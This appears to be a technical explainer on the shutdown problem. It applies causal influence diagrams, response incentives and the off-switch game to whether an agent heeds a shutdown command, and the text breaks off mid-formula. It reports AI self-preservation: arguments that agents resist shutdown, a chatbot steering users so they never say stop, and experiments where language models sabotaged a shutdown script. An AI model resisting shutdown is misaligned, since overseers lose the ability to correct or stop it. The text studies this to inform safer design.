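# Causal Incentive Analysis of Corrigibility: When Agents Respond to Shutdown Commands

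## The shutdown problem and the diagrams used to analyse it

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction by its overseers, without manipulating them, even when the correction is switching it off. The shutdown problem is the part of corrigibility concerned with designing an artificial agent that pursues its goals competently and still stops when a human tells it to. This is difficult because, for an agent that picks whatever best serves its goal, a command to stop is usually an obstacle. Causal influence diagrams represent a decision problem as a graph, with arrows for causes and for available information. One can often use the graph to work out whether an agent has reason to act on the command.

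### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Omohundro (2008) made the argument with a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so staying on serves that goal. The argument doesn't depend on a fear of death or on anything special about chess. Stuart Russell's version, quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Staying on is an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues for the sake of another goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies this point to the reassurance roboticists often offer, that one can always pull the plug. A future in which the chess robot is unplugged scores very low on its utility function, and a simple chess utility function gives no negative weight to harming the person who tries to unplug it.

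An agent can avoid shutdown by ignoring the command or by making sure that no one gives it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could shape the conversation so that the person never tells it to stop. If the person did tell it to stop, it could open a new chat window and carry on.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) claim in *Corrigibility* that an agent has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown for almost any utility function. A theorem of Turner and colleagues gives this claim some formal support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains the theorem with a small virtual environment in which an agent's first move is to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Shutdown leads only back to itself, so it closes off every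 later option. For most ways of assigning rewards to the states, an optimal agent is at least as likely to enter either room as to shut down, and shutdown is the best move only under a rather particular reward function. However, this result is about most possible reward functions, and designers do not choose an agent's objective at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals and still conflict with its goals as a whole, if they include respect for what humans prefer. Without assumptions about what the goals are and how much each weighs, the general argument does not show that a given agent will resist shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea of convergent goals, but proves that in many situations no such goal ranks the agent's options at all, so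 we cannot use the general argument to predict what the agent will do there.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models were solving a list of maths problems when they learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. Prompting them to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. These were 2025 models working on a task with nothing at stake. Models clearly can resist shutdown, but unclear instructions seem to explain much of the resistance.

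So "almost any goal" is a reason for concern, but we still have to work out what each agent would do given its objective.

### What corrigibility asks for

Soares and colleagues set out four informal requirements. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. make no attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when these break, or at least tell the programmers about the damage;
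4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which means that any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

The same paper also lists five conditions on the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button, one of which is that the function must not reward the agent for getting its own button pressed. Later work refers to both lists. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of decision problems that contain, among other things, a shutdown action and an action that rewires the agent's reward. It proves that no single reward function, with the agent maximising its discounted sum, satisfies all five conditions across that class.

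Soares and colleagues think that adding penalties to the utility function, for deception, blocking the button and so on, is the wrong remedy. If the agent still gains when its programmers hold a false belief, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of producing that belief that its code doesn't define as deception. Even if this search is likely to fail, Soares and colleagues would rather have an agent with no incentive to run it.

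That aim requires a way to tell which incentives a design creates before anyone builds it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a goal and an environment together produce secondary objectives, which a graph of the two can reveal. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them instead to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimise an objective.

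### The robot diagram

Suppose a robot is carrying out a task without knowing whether it is harmful. A human who has some idea tells the robot to continue or shut down. The robot hears the command and then continues or stops. Four variables describe this situation.

| Variable | Kind of node | Values | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, the state of the task | structure | 0 = harmful, 1 = fine | none |
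| H, the command | structure | 0 = "shut down", 1 = "carry on" | from L |
| D, the robot's decision | decision | 0 = stop, 1 = continue | from H |
| U, the utility | utility | a real number | from L and from D |

The diagram is the chain L → H → D → U with one extra arrow, L → U. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its links are arrows and no path along them returns to its starting point.

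A structure node represents a fact about the world that is determined by its causes. A decision node represents something the agent chooses. A utility node represents a quantity the agent tries to maximise, and if there are several, the agent maximises their sum. In this example, the arrow from L to U shows that the designers gave the robot an objective that depends on whether the task does harm. The chess robot's objective has no such arrow.

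Arrows into structure and utility nodes represent causal influence. The arrow H → D is an information arrow, which means that the robot knows the command when it decides. The arrow does not specify what the robot does with that knowledge. A decision's parents, the nodes with arrows directly into it, are the agent's observations.

The missing arrows are as informative as the ones present. There is no arrow from L to D because the robot cannot directly observe whether the task is harmful. There is none from H to U, so the words "shut down" affect U only through what the robot does. There is also none from D to H, because the command comes before the decision. An incentive to influence the command can arise only in a larger diagram, where the agent also acts before the human speaks. The robot diagram also makes the simplifying assumption that deciding to stop is the same as stopping.

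Carey and Everitt give two reasons for restricting the analysis to one yes-or-no shutdown command. First, a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. Second, a longer interaction can be divided into moments at each of which the system could shut down, so a single step works as a snapshot of the whole.

### From a graph to a model

The graph records which variables depend on which, but not how strong each effect is or whether it is positive or negative. Many quite different situations therefore share the robot diagram, including ones where the human is nearly always right, where the human guesses, and where harmful tasks are very rare.

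A structural causal influence model fills in the rest. It attaches to each variable an exogenous variable, written E with the variable's name, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out. It gives each non-decision variable a structural function, a rule that fixes its value exactly once its parents and its exogenous variable have values:

- L = f^L(E^L)
- H = f^H(L, E^H)
- U = f^U(L, D, E^U)

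All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables. For example, E^H might represent whether the human makes a mistake. If E^H = 0, the human is attentive and H = L, so the command is "carry on" for a fine task and "shut down" for a harmful one. If E^H = 1, the human gives the wrong command, H = 1 − L. The function f^U might be highest when the robot continues a fine task, lowest when it continues a harmful one, and in between when it stops.

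The last part of the model is a probability distribution P over the exogenous variables, which the framework assumes are independent of one another. If haste tended to make both the task dangerous and the human careless, it would therefore need its own node instead of being included in E^L and E^H. Everitt and colleagues (2021) write the whole model as a tuple M = ⟨G, **E**, **F**, P⟩, where G is the graph, **E** the exogenous variables, **F** the functions and P the distribution.

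D has no structural function because the agent is meant to supply it. That function is the agent's policy π, which maps the command (and, if the agent randomises, the value of E^D) to a decision. With two commands and two actions, the robot has four deterministic policies: always continue, always stop, obey the command, or do the opposite.

An optimal policy gives the highest expected utility, E^π[U], where the expectation is taken over the exogenous variables. The graph alone does not determine which of the four policies is optimal, because that depends on the functions and on P. It depends on how often tasks are harmful, how often the human makes a mistake, and how bad it is to continue a harmful task compared with abandoning a fine one. In this framework, "the agent" consists only of an objective, a set of observations and the assumption that it follows an optimal policy.

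### Changing the command

Once the robot has a policy, every variable in the diagram has a function that determines its value. The result, M^π, is an ordinary structural causal model of the kind Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. The values of the exogenous variables, collectively ε, then determine L, H, D and U, in that order.

An intervention changes such a model from outside. The intervention do(H = 0) replaces the function f^H with the constant 0 and leaves every other function unchanged. The command is now "shut down" whatever the state of the task, so the arrow from L to H has no effect. All later variables take their values as usual, given the new command.

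Setting a variable differs from observing it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with a lawn and a sprinkler that is on half the time. Observing that the grass is healthy raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 90 per cent. If somebody transplants healthy grass onto the lawn, the probability stays at 50 per cent, because replacing the grass does not affect the sprinkler. The same distinction applies to the human's command to the robot. When the human is mostly right, a "shut down" command is evidence that the task is harmful, so P(L = 0 | H = 0) is higher than P(L = 0). If somebody sets the command from outside, it is not evidence about the task, so P(L = 0 | do(H = 0)) equals P(L = 0).

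This determines exactly what the agent would do if the command were different, which is what an overseer cares about. In a case ε where the task is fine and the human is attentive, H = 1. If the policy is to obey the command, then D(ε) = 1 and the robot continues. We then hold ε fixed, apply do(H = 0) and run the functions again. The task is still fine, but the command is now "shut down", so the robot stops and D_{H=0}(ε) = 0, where the subscript marks the intervention. Under the policy "always continue", D is 1 with or without the intervention, so the command has no effect on the decision.

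A counterfactual compares two versions of the same case, here with different commands. Separating out the exogenous variables makes it possible to hold them fixed while changing the command. The policy also stays fixed. The robot does not notice the tampering and choose a new rule, so a robot that follows commands will obey a planted command just as it obeys a real one. Until the robot has a policy, there is no answer to how it would respond to a different command.

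### Tracing what the command reveals

The other question to put to the diagram is about information. Does the command tell the robot anything about the utility it can expect? A procedure called d-separation answers this from the arrows alone. It looks at every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows while walking, and checks whether each path is open or blocked given the set of variables whose values are already known. Three patterns cover every intermediate node on a path:

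- **Chain**, A → B → C. The path is open, and knowing B blocks it.
- **Fork**, A ← B → C. The path is open, and knowing B blocks it.
- **Collider**, A → B ← C. The path is blocked, and knowing B, or any descendant of B, opens it.

A path is open only if it is open at every intermediate node. If all the paths between two variables are blocked, the variables are d-separated; otherwise they are d-connected.

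Two paths connect H and U in the robot diagram. The first, H → D → U, is a chain in which the command influences the decision, which influences the utility. The second, H ← L → U, is a fork in which the state of the task causes the command and, in part, the utility.

When no variables are known, both paths between H and U are open. When the robot weighs up a particular action, such as continuing, it treats D as known and estimates how good the result will be. Knowing D blocks the chain. The fork stays open because the robot doesn't know L, so the command still carries information about the outcome of continuing. If the robot could also observe L, the fork would be blocked and H and U would be d-separated. Someone who knows both what the task is like and what the robot did learns nothing more about the utility from the human's command.

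Neither path contains a collider. Adding the human's slip, E^H, as a node with an arrow into H creates one. The path from the slip to the utility is E^H → H ← L → U, with the collider at H. Before any command arrives, this path is blocked, since whether the human is careless has no bearing on whether the task is harmful. Once the robot has heard "shut down", the path opens and facts about the human become relevant to the robot. Either the task is harmful or the human slipped, so learning that the human was attentive establishes that the task is harmful.

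The procedure has a guarantee that Carey takes from Pearl. If two variables are d-separated given some set, they are independent given that set in every model with that graph, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. If they are d-connected given the set, they are dependent given it in almost all such models.

### Why test the graph?

An overseer can use a test on the graph to predict how an agent will treat a shutdown command, without examining the agent's internals or issuing the command many times and watching. The test requires the agent's objective, a causal description of its surroundings, and the assumption that it pursues the objective optimally. An overseer can therefore apply the test to a design that nobody has built. As the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues points out, an overseer can also use it to compare training methods, because different methods can lead to different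 diagrams.

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues call the method's focus on structure both a strength and a weakness. Its formal conclusions hold even when nobody knows how strongly one variable affects another. But the method cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and whoever draws the diagram has to know what causes what. They think this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, since much of the structure follows from design choices. For example, a designer who fits no sensor for L knows that there is no arrow from L to D.

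Carey gives the simplest example of such a test: an observation O, a decision D and a utility U, joined as O → D → U. Once D is known, O gives no further information about U, so the agent can ignore O without losing utility. The robot diagram reduces to this pattern if the designers remove the arrow L → U, so that the robot's objective doesn't account for harm. This removes the fork, and the only path from the command to the utility then runs through the robot's decision. Some policy that ignores the command is therefore optimal, however reliable the human and however dangerous the task.

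With the arrow L → U restored, the graph alone no longer determines whether the command is useful to the robot. The command is worth heeding under some choices of functions and probabilities and worthless under others, such as when the human's commands are pure guesswork. A good graphical test is both sound and complete. It is sound if, whenever it rules out a feature for a graph, no model with that graph has the feature. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out a feature, at least one model with that graph has it.

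## When an optimal agent must respond to a command

To find out whether the robot must respond to the human, we need to assign numbers to the robot diagram (L → H → D → U, with the extra arrow L → U).

### A robot that needs the command

Suppose that 10 per cent of tasks are harmful. Continuing is worth +10 if the task is fine and −50 if it is harmful, and stopping is worth 0 in both cases. The human gives the right command 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the task is harmful.

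The robot then hears "shut down" in 18 per cent of cases. In half of these the task is harmful, and in the other half the task is fine and the human has made a mistake. So after "shut down" the probability of harm is 0.5, and continuing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, which makes stopping better. After "carry on" the probability of harm is just over 1 per cent, and continuing is worth about 9.3. Every optimal policy therefore obeys both commands, and the robot's expected utility is 7.6.

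Without the command, the robot would have to treat all tasks alike. Always stopping is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the best it could do is 4. The command adds 0.18 × 20 = 3.6, because the robot avoids an expected loss of 20 in 18 per cent of cases.

An observation like this one is material, meaning that its removal lowers the best expected utility the agent can reach. If V*(M) is the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in the model M, the command is material when

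V*(M without the arrow H → D) < V*(M).

In this model, 4 < 7.6.

### From useful information to required responses

Materiality applies only to what an agent already observes. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues extended the idea to any variable that is not an effect of the decision. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if its best expected utility is higher with an information arrow from that variable to the decision than without one. This is the idea of positive value of information, which decision analysts have used since the 1960s.

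One example is a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The step count is useful because it reflects the user's physical activity, which the system can't measure. The distance estimate adds no information once the system has the step count. The system also has an observation incentive for physical activity itself, so it may try to infer the activity from the steps. If the diagram is incomplete, the system may even find a way to observe the activity directly, much as a poker player might peek at an opponent's cards.

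An observation incentive is therefore a reasonable guide to what an agent would benefit from knowing, but a poor guide to what it will do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot has an observation incentive for the altitude, because knowing it would help, but the altitude can't affect the pilot's decisions.

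The same thing happens with a robot whose receiver is broken. Repairing the receiver would raise the robot's expected utility from 4 to 7.6, so the robot has an observation incentive for the command. But it can't receive the command, and its best policy is to always continue. An overseer who inferred from the observation incentive that the robot would obey a command to stop would be wrong every time.

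Carey and colleagues introduced the response incentive to fix this. It applies to variables that an agent has both the ability and a reason to respond to. They illustrate it with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test:

- The number of graduate students in the class affects attendance, and the lecturer knows it, so it can have a response incentive.
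- The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, but these have no bearing on the test.
- Knowing which students will be ill would help, but the lecturer can't find this out in advance.

An agent can also have a response incentive for a variable without having an observation incentive for it. Suppose a robot has a perfect sensor for whether its task is harmful, and the task becomes harmful if a person walks into the work area. Telling the robot where the person is would add nothing to the sensor reading, so the robot has no observation incentive for the person's position. But if the person walks in, the reading changes and the robot stops, so it has a response incentive for the person's position.

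In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues treat value of information and the response incentive as two ways of extending materiality beyond the agent's observations. A material observation provides useful information and influences every optimal decision. Value of information extends the usefulness, while the response incentive extends the influence, which is the relevant property for predicting whether a robot will act on a shutdown command.

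### The definition

The 2021 paper defines the response incentive in two stages. A policy *responds* to a variable X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the background variables for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value x changes the agent's decision in at least one case. X has a *response incentive* if all optimal policies respond to X.

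The only optimal policy for the robot with the working receiver is to obey, so the command has a response incentive. The state of the task also has a response incentive, although the robot has no sensor for it. If someone changes the task from fine to harmful while the human is attentive, the human says "shut down" and the robot stops.

The definition contains three quantifiers (all optimal policies, some intervention, some setting), and they differ a lot in how demanding they are.

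Because the incentive requires all optimal policies to respond to the command, a single optimal policy that ignores it is enough to remove the incentive. Suppose that after "shut down", continuing and stopping were worth exactly the same. The robot would then lose nothing by either obeying or ignoring the human, so we could not predict which it would do from the assumption that it is optimal.

The definition requires only "some intervention" and "some setting", so an agent counts as responding if one change to the command would change its decision in one possible case, even a very rare one. The definition also doesn't specify how the decision must change, so a robot that reliably did the opposite of what it was told would count as responding.

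The order of the quantifiers also matters. Every optimal policy must respond to some intervention, but which intervention, and in which case, may differ from one policy to another.

In his 2024 thesis, Carey extends the definition from single variables to sets of variables. A policy responds to a set if some joint change to the variables in the set would alter the decision in some case. Suppose the human gives each command both by voice and by pressing a button, and the two always agree. One optimal policy listens only to the voice and another watches only the button, so neither channel has a response incentive on its own. Checking the channels one at a time would therefore suggest that the robot need not respond to the human. But no optimal policy ignores both channels, so the voice and the button have a response incentive as a set. An overseer who installs a backup channel for the command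 needs this version of the definition.

The thesis also allows "soft" interventions, which replace a variable's function with another function instead of a constant. This makes the notation more general but does not change which variables qualify. In any single case ε, the new function produces a particular value, and setting the variable to that value would have the same effect on the decision.

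### Testing the graph

Checking the definition directly requires all of the model's functions and probabilities. If we have only the diagram, we can ask whether it *admits* a response incentive, meaning that at least one model with that diagram has one. For a diagram with one decision, we can answer this in three steps.

1. **Find the requisite observations.** Take each observation in turn. It is requisite if it is d-connected to some utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations.
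2. **Delete the other information arrows.** Remove the arrow into the decision from every observation that is not requisite. The result is the minimal reduction of the diagram.
3. **Look for a directed path.** The original diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision.

In symbols, an observation W is non-requisite if

W ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {W},

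where ⊥ stands for d-separation, U^D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D, and Pa^D is the set of observations.

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper gives a way to carry out the first step by hand. The analyst marks the decision and all the observations except the one being tested, follows the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node, then looks for a route from there back to the observation. This route starts by going backward, against the arrows. It can't pass through a marked node, but it can turn and go forward at any unmarked one. If it reaches a marked node while going forward, it can turn there and go backward again.

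In the robot diagram, the only observation is H, so we mark only D. We go forward from D to U, backward from U to L, and forward from L to H. Since we reach H, the command is requisite and its arrow to D stays. That arrow is a directed path from H to D, so the diagram admits a response incentive on the command. It also admits one on L, through L → H → D.

The second step matters when an agent has observations that it doesn't need. Suppose the robot also receives a typed transcript of the command, and the transcript depends on how careful the typist is. In the original diagram, a directed path runs from the typist's care through the transcript to the decision. But the transcript adds no information about the task once the robot has heard the command, so it is not requisite. Deleting the arrow from the transcript to the decision breaks the path, so no model with this diagram has a response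 incentive on the typist's care. The command stays requisite even with the transcript available, because the typist can make mistakes.

The table applies the test to four designs for the robot.

| Design | What happens to the arrow H → D | Does the diagram admit a response incentive on the command? |
|---|---|---|
| Original robot diagram | Stays, because H ← L → U is open | Yes |
| Objective takes no account of harm (no arrow L → U) | Deleted, because nothing connects H to U once D is known | No |
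| Robot observes L directly | Deleted, because knowing L blocks the fork | No |
| Receiver is broken | Was never there | No |

The robot that observes L directly may still be safe. If its objective properly accounts for harm, it will stop harmful tasks without being told. But it doesn't need the human, and if its objective is wrong, a human's command gives it no reason to stop.

The 2020 version of the test had three conditions: a directed path from X to some observation W, a directed path from the decision to a utility node, and d-connection between W and that utility node given the decision and the other observations. The last two conditions together make W a requisite observation, so the 2020 and 2021 versions always give the same result. The 2021 version is easier to apply because one reduced diagram works for every variable.

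Both versions require the arrows to be causal. Carey points out that materiality requires less, since it is only about which information is useful. Suppose somebody reversed the arrow between L and H in the robot diagram and chose the probabilities so that tasks and commands still occurred together as often as before. The optimal policy and its expected utility would stay the same. But there would be no directed path from L to the decision, so the test would wrongly rule out a response incentive on the state of the task.

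### Why the test works

The test is sound. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, then no model with the diagram has a response incentive on X. To prove this, it is enough to find, for each model, one optimal policy that never responds to X.

Each non-requisite observation is d-separated from the downstream utility, given the decision and all the other observations. By the intersection property of d-separation, the non-requisite observations are therefore jointly d-separated from the downstream utility, given only the decision and the requisite observations. So once the agent knows the requisite observations, the others don't change the downstream utility it should expect from any decision, or which decision is best. Utility nodes that are not downstream of the decision don't affect the choice, because the agent can't influence them.

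It follows that every model has an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, changing X can't change any observation this policy uses, so the policy makes the same decision with and without the change, in every case ε. Since this optimal policy does not respond to X, X has no response incentive.

The test is also complete, meaning that if there is a directed path, at least one model with the diagram has the incentive. D-connection alone is not enough to prove this. It guarantees that the variables are dependent in some model, but an observation can tell an agent something about its utility without affecting which decision is best. For example, a robot that learns that all the possible gains and losses from today's task are twice as large as usual should expect a different utility but still make the same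 decision.

The proof therefore needs a model in which every optimal policy responds. For the robot diagram, we can use a guessing game. Let L be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the command H be an exact copy of L. The robot chooses D from −1, 0 and 1, and its utility is U = L × D. It gets the highest possible utility, 1, when D matches L, and it can only guarantee a match by copying the command.

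If we set H to 0, a blank command with no information about L, the robot's decision can no longer depend on L. Since L is positive and negative equally often, the average of L × D is then 0 for any policy. An optimal policy averaged 1 before this intervention, so its decision must have changed in at least one case. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the command.

Paths with colliders need an extra step. Suppose the robot also observes whether the human is attentive. Let A = 1 if the human is attentive and A = −1 if the human slips, each with probability one half, and let H = L × A. Neither observation is useful alone, because the command is as likely to be wrong as right and attentiveness is unrelated to harm. But their product gives the state of the task, since H × A = L. The robot can get a utility of 1 every time only by using both, so every optimal policy responds to both. Carey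 uses the same method for diagrams of any size, adding one more sign for the agent to multiply by at each collider on the path from the observation to the utility.

Soundness was historically easier to prove than completeness. Carey credits earlier decision theorists, from 1998 onwards, with showing that non-requisite observations are immaterial. A 1999 attempt to prove the criterion for requisite observations complete showed only that an observation and the utility were dependent, which leaves open whether the observation changes the best decision. Everitt and colleagues present their proof of completeness for value of information as the first correct one, and it relies on the response incentive.

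### The same diagram without the incentive

Completeness guarantees only that some model has the incentive, which may not be the model we care about. The robot example from the start of the section illustrates this if we lower the proportion of harmful tasks from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and keep the payoffs and the human the same.

The robot now hears "shut down" in 10.8 per cent of cases. The task is harmful and the human is right in 0.9 per cent of all cases, and the task is fine and the human is mistaken in 9.9 per cent. After "shut down", the probability of harm is therefore 1 in 12, and the expected value of continuing is (11 × 10 − 50)/12 = +5, so the robot should continue.

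| Policy | Expected utility if 10% of tasks are harmful | Expected utility if 1% of tasks are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the command | **7.6** | 8.86 |
| Always continue | 4 | **9.4** |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the command | −3.6 | 0.54 |

The only optimal policy is now to continue regardless of the command. The robot gets 9.4 with or without the command, so the command is no longer material and the response incentive is gone. The robot's objective, the human's reliability and the diagram haven't changed. But the tasks have become safer, so most shutdown commands are now mistakes.

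With these payoffs and this human, the command has a response incentive only if between about 2.2 per cent and 64 per cent of tasks are harmful. Below that range, the robot always continues. Above the range, harm is so common that the robot stops even when the human says "carry on". At the lower limit, exactly 1 in 46, continuing and stopping are equally good after "shut down". Obeying is then only one of several optimal policies, so there is no response incentive, which requires every optimal policy to respond to the command.

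If the minimal reduction has no directed path, no model with the diagram has a response incentive. If there is a path, some models with the diagram have the incentive, but the model of our robot may not be one of them.

The robot example shows that the exceptions are not, in general, rare enough to disregard. Carey wrote in 2024 that it was still an open question how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits it, and suggested that an argument similar to the one for d-connection might settle it. D-connected variables are dependent in almost all models, because they are independent only if their effects cancel out exactly, and any small change to the numbers restores the dependence. Response incentives that the diagram admits can be absent much more often. The robot ignores the command across a whole range of probabilities, and small changes to the payoffs or to the human's reliability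 make no difference. It responds only if the command is strong enough evidence to reverse its decision, and quite ordinary numbers can make the evidence too weak.

### Fairness and shutdown

How much this limitation matters depends on whether the designer wants the agent to respond. Everitt and colleagues apply the response incentive to a fairness problem, where the designer wants decisions not to respond to a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, and to a shutdown problem, where the designer wants the agent to respond to the command. Work on assistive robots has also aimed for agents that respond to commands, for example in the off-switch game, which models a robot that is unsure what its user wants.

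A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if, for a person with given characteristics, changing the attribute from outside would not change the probability of any decision. It is a theorem that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

If some optimal policy never responds to the attribute, then changing the attribute never changes its decisions, so the policy is fair. Conversely, suppose an optimal policy is fair but chooses at random among several decisions. Because it is fair, changing the attribute doesn't change which decisions it might choose. A new policy can rank all possible decisions in a fixed order and always take the first one that the original policy might have chosen. This new policy is still optimal, and it never responds to the attribute.

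In one example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this made-up setting, race affects which high school a person attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. An older test for counterfactual fairness checks only for a directed path from the attribute to the decision, and both race and gender have one. The response incentive test is more informative because it distinguishes between them. High school is a requisite observation and gender is not, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. If the university stops giving the model the applicant's high school, the path from race to the decision disappears.

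The university can be certain that the redesigned model has no incentive to be unfair with respect to race, even without knowing how much schools differ or how much education affects grades. But the absence of an incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal predictor is fair. Because the model still receives gender as an input, training might produce an equally accurate predictor that treats men and women differently for no good reason. The university does know, however, that it can insist on a fair predictor without losing any accuracy.

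The designers of the robot are in a worse position. They want the incentive to be present, but the diagram can show at most that it is possible. They can still use the test to reject a design whose objective ignores harm or whose receiver doesn't work, because the diagram alone shows that such a robot has no incentive to respond. To show that a robot has the incentive, they also need the probabilities and payoffs. Carey notes that people with enough data can often calculate the property they care about directly, without the graph. For the robot, that means comparing the value of continuing with the value of stopping after a shutdown command, as we did above.

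## Commands as information about what humans want

In the examples so far, the robot stops on command because the human knows something about the task that the robot doesn't. Designers could rely on this more broadly through value learning, which means building an agent that tries to do whatever the human wants but starts out unsure what that is. For such an agent, a command to stop is evidence that it has misjudged what the human wants.

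### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action worth U_a to a human. The human knows U_a, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff. The robot moves first and has three options.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would let it act |
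|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | U_a | U_a |
| Wait for the human's decision | 0 | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The gain from deferring, Δ, is the expected payoff of waiting minus the expected payoff of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π^H(U_a) × U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0},

where π^H(U_a) is the probability that the human lets the robot act when the action is worth U_a.

A rational human lets the robot act whenever U_a is at least 0, and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore gives the robot every good action and none of the bad ones. Compared with switching itself off, it gains the value of the good actions. Compared with acting at once, it avoids the harm of the bad ones. The theorem for a rational human is that Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

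Δ = min{E[U_a | U_a > 0] × P(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] × P(U_a < 0)} ≥ 0.

If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is the only optimal choice, even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

We can check this with the payoffs from the robot example, where 10 per cent of tasks are harmful, continuing is worth +10 on a harmless task and −50 on a harmful one, and stopping is worth 0. With a human who never errs, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting at once is worth 4, so Δ = 5, which equals the expected harm avoided, 0.1 × 50. With the human who is right 90 per cent of the time, Δ is 7.6 − 4 = 3.6, the same amount the command added to the robot's expected utility. If consulting this human reduced the robot's utility by more than 3.6, the robot would do better to act alone, but the game includes no such penalty.

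The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, depends on its uncertainty about U_a. If its belief about U_a is normally distributed and the human is rational, Δ rises with the variance and falls as the mean moves away from zero. A robot that is certain of U_a gains nothing by waiting, and waiting is optimal for it only if the human is rational.

A robot with no idea what the human wants is not much use, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a version in which the robot gets a noisy reading of the human's preference. The payoff is highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra doubt strengthens the incentive to defer but lowers the payoff, and it lowers the payoff more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

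The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows, and the robot learns about it from the human's behaviour.

### The game as an influence diagram

The robot diagram can represent this game if L stands for what the human values. The arrows stay the same.

The robot's options in the game match three policies: acting at once is "always continue", switching itself off is "always stop", and waiting is "obey the command". The timing differs slightly because the robot in the game decides whether to defer before the human speaks. But a policy also fixes in advance how the robot will respond to each command, so the comparison between the three policies is the same.

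The command H and the utility U still share a cause, L (H ← L → U), so the command is requisite and the diagram admits a response incentive on it.

If lightning triggers the off switch instead, the arrow L → H disappears, and with it the only open path from H to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion by algebra. If the switch trips with a fixed probability independent of U_a, the value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

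The human in the game makes choices, but the human's command, H, is a structure node in the diagram. Carey and Everitt model the command this way because they are analysing the agent's decision. This also lets them consider any pattern of human behaviour, including wholly irrational behaviour.

### When the human makes too many mistakes

Let q be the probability that the human's command is right, and keep the proportion of harmful tasks at 10 per cent. "Shut down" is then a correct command to stop a harmful task in 0.1q of all cases, and a mistaken command to stop a fine one in 0.9(1 − q). The robot does better to stop after "shut down" if the harm it avoids outweighs the benefit it gives up:

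50 × 0.1q > 10 × 0.9(1 − q)

5q > 9 − 9q

q > 9/14.

So the robot obeys "shut down" only if q, the probability that the human is right, is above 9/14, or about 64 per cent. If q is between 5/14 and 9/14, the robot continues regardless of what the human says. If q is below 5/14, it does the opposite of what the human says.

This threshold rises as harmful tasks become rarer. If 1 per cent of tasks are harmful, the same calculation gives 99/104, so the human has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time before the robot will stop. That is why the robot ignored a 90 per cent reliable human in that case.

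Real people don't make mistakes at a fixed rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a "noisily rational" human, who errs mostly when little is at stake and lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β)). The parameter β measures irrationality: the human is rational as β approaches 0 and tosses a coin as β becomes very large. If the robot's belief about U_a is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

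Δ = σ² × E[dπ^H/dU_a] − |μ| × P(C),

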